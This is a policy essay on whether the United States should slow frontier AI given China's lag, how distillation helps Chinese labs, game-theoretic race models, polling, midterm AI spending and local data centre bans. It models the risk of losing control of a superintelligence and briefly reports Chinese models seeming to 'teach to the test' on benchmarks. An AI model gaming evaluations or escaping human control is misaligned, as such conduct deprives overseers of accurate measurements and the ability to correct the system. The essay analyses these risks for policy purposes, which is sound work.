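Euronews (2026) doubts that China would slow down as it closes the gap with the United States. It cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Shortly after the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this as evidence that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

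Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a different Chinese strategy, "fast follow". China accepts that its models will lag by a year or two while it spends a decade catching up in chips, and it puts AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than America does. On this account, Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, or they would worry more about the lag. They would probably continue if America slowed down, but that doesn't mean they would race to take the lead. How much of its lead America would lose by slowing down then depends on how fast China can advance with nobody ahead to follow.

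### How far behind China is

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of "six months behind." The usual, backward-looking meaning is that American models were as good as today's Chinese models six months ago. The forward-looking meaning is that China will need another six months to match today's American models. Anyone considering a slowdown needs the forward-looking figure, which is less certain because it is a forecast.

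In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk combined several estimates to assess how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It puts China six to seven months behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of about seven months, but it dates models by their public release. American companies often hold their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead.

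Other estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with the test. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To the US Faster Than Before*. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* quotes him as saying that Chinese companies appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

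### How much China gains by following

Chinese companies keep up partly through distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in US Senate testimony as prompting one AI model for outputs that can be used to train another. It lets a company copy skills that a competitor taught its model through expensive reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

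ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. Besides distilling, a company that trails by a few months can buy older training data cheaply, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. Ideas spread quickly even without theft. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

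The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation reduces the top Chinese companies' lag behind the American ones by about 6.5 months. The American companies have about 16 times as much compute, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. ChinaTalk concludes that without following America, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

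### What a slowdown would do to the gap

The effect depends on which part of their work American companies slow down. Suppose that learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months, and that American companies delay the release of each new model by an extra six months. Chinese companies would then have to learn from models that are six months older, so they would fall back too. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap, counting unreleased models, would probably stay the same and might even widen. Delaying releases is therefore the safest option for a government afraid of losing its lead, but it also does the least to slow AI.

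A limit on training slows frontier AI development in America. ChinaTalk expects America to lose a sizable part of its lead as a result, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress.

Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth roughly 3.25 months. The table assumes that China's compute doesn't change and that copying always closes half the gap.

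| Compute that American companies keep for development | Lead from compute alone | Lead after copying |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A sixteenth | None | None |

So a moderate limit would leave America ahead, but a severe one might not. The AI Futures Project's main scheme would leave companies about 5% of their compute for making models more capable. If they now use half, that would be a tenfold cut, and by the same calculation America would be ahead by about two months before copying and one month after it.

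A complete stop would give up more of America's lead, since China could keep catching up while American models stood still. Once it caught up, however, China would have nobody to copy and far fewer chips than America. *America First*, by mtslive, points out that companies that depend on American models to progress may be unable to take the lead when those models stop improving.

### Objections to the estimates

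Chinese companies dispute that they owe so much to copying. Moonshot credits changes in architecture, not distillation, for the improvement in its Kimi K3 model, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese researchers with leading the world in making models more efficient. It also reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make Claude hard to surpass. If he is right, cutting China off from American models might eventually make it a stronger competitor.

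A more serious objection is that compute has not protected the American lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States tightened its chip controls. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, calculates that the abilities of open models, many of them Chinese, double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If this continued, open models would soon overtake closed ones. However, Mozilla promotes open models, and its data stop at 1 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

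The gap has probably widened since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that it could grow to nine months. The best American model scored 65 on one widely used index, and the best Chinese model scored 47. China is also losing access to chips. Computing power rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of its supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The new American rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, restricts the rentals. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

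Another weakness in the case for release delays is that American companies may already have stopped most of the copying. Anthropic says that its latest defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, China will fall further behind anyway, and delaying releases will do little more to slow it. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much distillation helps.

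Even a perfect estimate would not settle how large a lead is enough. Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than the lead they have over China. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that in practice the answer is always "further". She also thinks Americans exaggerate several of China's advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to make full use of it.

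David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Selling the chips may make commercial sense, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that every month counts.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose China would continue and could catch up. Whether the United States should race then depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. People who think racing is always the better choice usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, like the one below. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for China.

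| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Game theorists call such a choice dominant. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1, even though each would get 3 if both paused.

In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, each side would rather have nobody race than win alone. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but who are each tempted to chase a hare instead. The payoffs below are from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

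| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here racing is the better choice only if the other side races. Neither side has a reason to change course if both pause or if both race, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, the United States should pause if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will pause too.

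### How competition erodes safety

Rivals can also cut a few precautions at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple mathematical model of a race. Each team has a random skill level and chooses a safety level, with less safety allowing more speed. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, teams consider another team's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 they don't care who wins.

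The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, in a race where skill can vary by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

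More teams and more hostility make the race more dangerous, as expected, but more surprisingly, so does more information. Two teams that know nothing each expect to win half the time, so cutting precautions would risk a good prospect for a small gain in speed. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut them, because lower safety would hurt it only if it won, which is unlikely. When all the teams can see each other's skill, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if hostility is low and skill matters little, but having no knowledge is always safest.

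By this reasoning, OpenAI took a risk when it published figures that help competitors judge how advanced its models are. However, the teams in this race can't make agreements. Countries that had agreed to stop would need to know whether the other side was still training, which is different from knowing how good its models are.

The race model also supports the argument for a large lead. When everyone's skill is public and enmity is 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster, while one who is 1 ahead takes no risk. Anthropic makes a similar case in its policy proposals, hoping that democracies will secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a neck-and-neck race.

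### When pausing pays

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, drop this assumption. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and their paper has not been through peer review. They have two states choose between racing and pausing, and a safe victory is worth 1. Four variables determine what each state should do:

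- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a state that loses safely gets nothing. At 0.7, it gets 0.3.
- The cost of lost control is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for everyone. A cost of 2 means that it would be twice as bad as winning would be good.
- Uncertainty determines how often the state with less capability or speed wins anyway.

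A state that races develops AI faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of that AI. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The surveys did not measure how much of the danger comes from racing.

Depending on the variables, the states end up in one of four situations. In "Safe Harmony," they both pause. In "Trust," each should pause if the other does. In "Subversion," the leader pauses while the state behind it races. In "Preemption," both race.

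Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner's advantage is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.1. Each wins half the time if both pause or both race, but a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time. If the harm from lost control is 1, a state that races against a pausing rival has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57, slightly more than the 0.50 it would get if both paused. The table gives one state's expected payoff in this case and after two changes.

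| | Cost 1, winner's advantage 1 | Cost 2, winner's advantage 1 | Cost 1, winner's advantage 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.27 |

In the starting case, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. Raising the harm from lost control from 1 to 2 turns this into a trust game, in which each should pause if the other does. The change occurs at about 1.59. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 has the same effect without raising the harm, because losing the race is then less bad.

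Even in a trust game, a state may need to be very confident that its rival will pause. At a cost of 2, it should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too, whereas Katzke and Futerman's payoffs imply a threshold of about 11%. Neither set of numbers comes from measurement, so we can learn little about how easily countries could escape the situation by calling it a trust game.

If the risk of losing control is 15%, a state should pause even if its rival races when losing control would be more than about 8.86 times as bad as victory would be good. At $10 million each, an ordinary value for a human life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. If losing control killed all of them, the United States should race only if victory were worth more than $380 trillion, about 13 years of American GDP. A government can therefore justify racing only if it values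 victory enormously, counts fewer of the deaths, or thinks the risk is much lower than 15%.

A lead also changes the outcome. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a racer gains in speed, and the cost is 2. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does, and the rival should race. The leader would still win 62% of the time. This resembles what Americans fear from slowing down alone, but here the leader does better by pausing than by racing.

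That result depends largely on how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. In their model, a state that pauses takes maximum precautions but can still build superintelligence and win. If both states pause, one of them still ends up safely in control of a superintelligence. This is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. A country that stopped development could not have a 62% chance of winning, and if both stopped, neither would get a superintelligence.

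The paper itself lists other omissions. The states choose only once, though real governments could watch each other and adjust. They can't choose Amodei's proposal, which is to keep developing AI at a slower, safer pace. The model treats each state as a single rational actor, whereas a president has to win elections. Both states face the same known cost of losing control of AI, so the model can't show what happens when only one government fears that outcome.

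Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see that cost as high, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, international summits and new AI safety institutes as evidence. These show concern, but none of them required a government to give up much.

### Whether racing defeats itself

People who argue for racing usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence could defeat any other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that it would give a "decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. If so, the United States can't allow China to build superintelligence first.

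Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing a terrible idea. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the system was finished. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the American effort gains little, but if they can't, the American lead gives China more reason to use force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on their work, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

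They see three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. America might hide the project, but the size of the data centres makes that unlikely. Or China might believe it could still win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

The assumption also implies a higher risk of losing control of the AI. If AI improved gradually, other countries would have time to copy it or intervene, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. That advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which would leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the AI. The argument for racing is therefore weak in both cases, because being six months behind is bad but survivable if progress is gradual, and winning may be nearly as dangerous as losing if it is sudden. They add that even a controlled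 superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that the race is really a trust game is less secure, because it requires governments to prefer mutual restraint to winning. A government that thinks its scientists can control superintelligence may not have that preference. Leaders might also be tempted by the concentration of power that the paper warns about. China might decide not to attack American data centres for fear of nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control, but a government would need a view on this to rank the outcomes.

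They also describe a case in which racing is rational. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States should therefore build. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%, the United States should not build, even though China might still cheat. A country that thought its own project had a 1% chance of disaster would demand a far more reliable agreement.

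Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about reaching a reliable agreement to slow AI, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. By 2026 that expectation looked doubtful, since the leading companies were using the same chips and often the same models for research and for ordinary customers. No reliable agreement is available today, but neither the United States nor China is known to have proposed one to the other.

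## Public concern and its weak pull on policy

Most American voters would side with a politician who wanted to slow AI. In NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Yet no American law limits the pace of frontier development.

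### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute has polled Americans on both of its main proposals. Roussel and colleagues report that about 60% supported the six-month pause it called for in 2023, and that 64% later said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute had a motive to word its questions favourably, but Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the second result. The second position is easy to agree with because few people want a company to build something dangerous and make it safe afterwards, and the statement doesn't mention anything they would lose by waiting.

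People in most other countries seem less worried. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. That question covers chatbots and face recognition as much as superintelligence, so it is a poor guide to how many people abroad would support a ban.

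Survey questions that include a trade-off are more informative. In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China in AI. About 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But the question didn't specify how much slower, and people who already dislike AI may consider a slowdown a benefit.

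Pollsters could test support more strictly by asking whether people would accept a smaller pension, more expensive software or a one-year Chinese lead. Economists estimate how much people value a clean river by quoting different amounts to different respondents and measuring how fast support falls as the amount rises. There is little evidence of this kind about a pause in AI, so the public's willingness to pay for one is largely unmeasured.

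Many Americans also fear AI harms that a slowdown in frontier development would only partly address. In April 2026, researchers at Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults about a long list of fears, including specific questions on AI for the first time. Fear that AI would harm politics ranked third, at 51.9%, and fear that it would harm the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. A voter who worries about faked campaign videos might be content with a law requiring labels on them.

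### What decides their votes

People reported that fear of AI hardly affected how they voted in the midterms. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

This looks inconsistent with CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The two pollsters probably measured different things. Voters asked to pick the issue that mattered most will usually pick the economy, even if AI mattered too, but voters who rate each issue separately can call several of them major. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that Gallup had 1,057 registered voters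 rate 11 issues in October. Half called the economy extremely important, half said the same of healthcare, and 47% said so of the war in Iran. Climate change, another danger whose worst effects lie in the future, came last at 29%.

Politicians have more to fear from a voter's main issue than from lesser ones, because someone who puts the economy first is unlikely to change sides over AI. Still, Buchanan's 1% probably understates how much AI mattered. Ohio voters connected data centres with the cost of living because the buildings push up electricity prices, so someone who voted on the cost of living may have had data centres in mind. AI can also become an economic issue through jobs. In September, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*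 (Saad, 2026).

Voters with other priorities may still welcome action on AI. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. But these voters might not notice what kind of action they got, so a member of Congress can satisfy most of them with legislation on chatbots for children or electricity bills, without slowing frontier research.

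### Why the few often beat the many

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with much at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. If a group wins a law that it wants, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to help. Each of them therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others. In a simple version of the argument, a member has a selfish reason to pay for a campaign only if

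(member's share of the group's gain) × (group's gain) × (rise in the chance of winning) > cost of the campaign.

Suppose a safety law would cost AI investors $10 billion and be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, or $34 billion in total. An investor who owns 5% of the industry would lose $500 million if the law passed. A $25 million campaign that made the law ten percentage points less likely to pass would save that investor $50 million on average, so funding it would be profitable. A citizen who spent the same amount to make the law ten points more likely to pass would gain $10 on average. The law's benefits would be more than three times its costs, but only its opponents would have a selfish reason to campaign.

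Large groups can sometimes overcome this problem by offering benefits only to members, as trade unions do with legal help. A campaign to prevent human extinction has little to offer its members alone, since its success would also save everyone else.

Access to officials follows the pattern Olson described. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

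### Money in the midterms

The election money was more evenly divided. Leading the Future, a network of political funds launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, launched months later with money from Dario Amodei and other safety advocates. Amodei gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

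The table compares their spending with that of some other large donors, using figures from NDTV Profit and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The sums overlap because the individuals' totals include gifts to groups such as Leading the Future. Much of the money was unrelated to AI.

| Spender | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | over $445 million |
| Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund | $166 million |
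| Andreessen and Horowitz | $116 million |
| Public First | over $63 million |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million |
| Greg Brockman and his wife | $50 million |

Olson's argument gives no reason to expect the side wanting stricter rules to spend more. But he allowed that one member of a group might care enough, or be rich enough, to pay for everybody. Both networks drew largely on technology money, so the worried public was relying on a few wealthy people, some of whom build frontier AI. A central dispute between the two sides was whether Congress should replace state AI laws with a single federal system, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. They weren't arguing about whether to slow AI development.

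Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June. Sledge, using election-commission records, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so money can't have settled the race by itself. Other state legislators may still have noticed that writing an AI law can attract $8 million in opposition spending. The victory also hurt the industry's side. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million, and Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future's main fund, said he would not give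 again.

Both networks mostly withdrew after the primaries. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to closely contested races in the general election. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked fund spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

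The spending also secured little loyalty from candidates. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

The industry needs only a few loyal politicians, because it has to stop a bill at just one stage, and 41 senators can do that with a filibuster. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, thinks that members of Congress now fear voters more than the industry's money. If he is right, the industry will find it harder to block all AI legislation, but it may still be able to remove the parts that would slow it down.

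### Why stopping gets more expensive

A slowdown that companies could afford this year may ruin some of them in three years, because they are signing contracts that assume rapid growth. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone agreed to buy computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's total commitments of roughly $800 billion would come to $80 billion a year, more than the $67 billion it would earn annually at its third-quarter rate. The actual payment dates will differ, but Anthropic clearly needs to keep growing to meet its commitments.

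Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far in concluding that this capital "bets on speed" and will not let the companies slow down. Money already spent is no reason to carry on, because it is gone whatever a company does next, but contracts for future payments do make a pause more expensive. A company that paused could otherwise save a large part of its expenses by renting fewer chips. Under such a contract it still owes the full amount, although it can cover part of this by using the spare chips to serve customers, at least until they leave for a competitor with a better model.

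The contracts also create new opponents of a slowdown. If a cloud company borrows money to build data centres for Anthropic, it needs Anthropic to pay, and so do its lenders. Each has a lot at stake, so Olson's argument implies that they will campaign hard.

Ordinary savers acquire a stake too. Index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares in November, and many people save for retirement through such funds. A woman with $100,000 in her pension, a fifth of it in companies whose value depends on AI, would lose $10,000 if a pause halved the value of those companies. Her next statement would show the loss but not how much safer the pause had made her.

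Jobs and daily habits have a similar effect, though its strength depends on what a law prohibits. Electricians who build data centres would lose work under any long pause in construction. A firm that has reorganised its accounts department around AI would suffer if the government banned today's models, but would hardly be affected by a ban only on training new ones.

The danger of a crash is already a political issue. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that on 29 October progressive members of the House introduced a resolution that taxpayers should not rescue AI companies if their boom collapses. A pause could cause such a collapse, so polls taken before savers and workers have felt any loss may overstate how much support a pause would keep.

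### Data centres as a test

People concerned about power, water and land have already made AI companies bear costs. Olson's collective action problem is smaller for the neighbours of a proposed data centre, because there are few of them, each expects noise or higher bills, and a handful of volunteers can change the result of a town vote. Barry Blankenship started leading a resistance group in Trenton, Ohio, after developers proposed two projects near his home, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In November, 80% of Trenton's voters approved a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power.

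Trenton's measure was one of 41 local ones on data centres that day, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. They rejected 13 proposals that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them, and approved 27 that restricted or opposed them. The table groups those 27 using the count in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article for Ballotpedia, which tracks American ballot measures. Fifteen were in Ohio.

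| What voters approved | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 |
| Partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Zoning rules | 2 |
| Public vote required for large projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |

Some of these limits will be hard to undo. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Despite the headline, all the measures were local rather than statewide.

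Opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% opposed it strongly (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Gallup, 2026). In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% were opposed, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, Talking Points Memo, 2026).

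Communities that refuse a data centre give up potential tax revenue and investment. In CBS polling earlier in 2026, more people expected data centres to be good for local tax revenue than bad for it. The research foundation of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which favours the projects, says past and planned investment in data centres in the state will reach $40 billion by 2030.

But few people give it up to make AI safer. Asked in the August survey to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its makers. Most opponents would presumably also object to a steelworks that used as much water and power, so the votes are weak evidence of what they would give up to slow AI.

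Dislike of AI may still make people less tolerant of data centres. CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose having a data centre near them, while those who expect it to help are more open to one. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he told them that data centres run satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres should be built.

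This opposition moved politicians, which general unease about AI has rarely done. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had made data centres central to her campaign. It is hard to say how much the issue contributed to her victory. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and a link remained after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. But Democrats won in many places that year, and some people may have turned against data centres because they disliked the Republicans' closeness to the technology industry.

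### Slowing AI or moving it

For now, the votes will mostly change where companies build data centres. In Ohio, which has more than 200 planned or under construction, projects with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU. State laws often protect existing approvals, and demand for computing power is as strong as before, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A developer that loses a vote in one town can apply in another. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, points out that some parts of the country want the investment.

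Scarcity also benefits whoever already has a site. The National Law Review reports early signs that approved data centres with a power supply are becoming more valuable and that their owners may be able to charge higher rents. A frontier company that secured its sites early might therefore gain an advantage over smaller competitors, which would have to pay more.

Even a national shortage of compute might not slow frontier AI development much. By the Institute for Progress's figures, losing half its compute sets a company back about 3.25 months. If local opposition left American companies with 10% less compute than they would otherwise have had, the delay would be about two weeks by the same calculation. Companies could shorten the delay further by charging customers more and keeping the chips for research. The effect would also come late, because a data centre that voters reject in 2026 would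 have taken time to build.

Wider bans could have more effect. Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures to put a ban on large data centres into the state constitution. If several big states did the same, companies would have to build in less convenient places or abroad. Days after the midterms, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. If he carried out that threat while states banned data centres at home, the two policies together might slow American AI more than anything Congress is likely to pass, although neither is meant to make AI safer. They would also be a clumsy way to slow AI, since a ban on data centres restricts the computers that stream films and store hospital records as much as those that train frontier models.

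## How warnings about AI have led to backlash and to racing

Backlash is organised resistance that a warning or restriction itself provokes. In a backlash, the attempt to slow AI creates new opponents or gives existing ones a cause to raise money for. This differs from indifference, which voters showed when only 1% of them said AI drove their choice in the midterms, and from reasoned disagreement. An economist who reads a safety bill and concludes that it would do more harm than good would probably say so regardless of how its sponsors had argued for it.

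In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blames people who warned about AI's risks for much of the resistance to their warnings. He writes that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He argues that this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks. If he is right, milder warnings would have achieved more, but they might have made little difference if opponents had other reasons to resist.

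### The pause letter and the OpenAI board

The early critics of the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause mostly offered reasoned objections, but they disagreed with each other. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter spread hype about imaginary digital minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI research team, objected that only governments could enforce a pause, and that it would set a terrible precedent for governments to halt technologies they didn't understand.

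The argument soon became more hostile. A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too short and that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. An online movement called effective accelerationism, which wants AI to advance as fast as possible, gained followers that year. In October the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the enemy's ideas and compared slowing AI to murder, arguing that AI could save lives. Less than two years later he helped fund Leading the Future.

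No company paused because of the letter, and Musk, who signed it, had registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

OpenAI's board seemed better able to slow AI than any letter-writer. It controlled the company through a nonprofit with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and his staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

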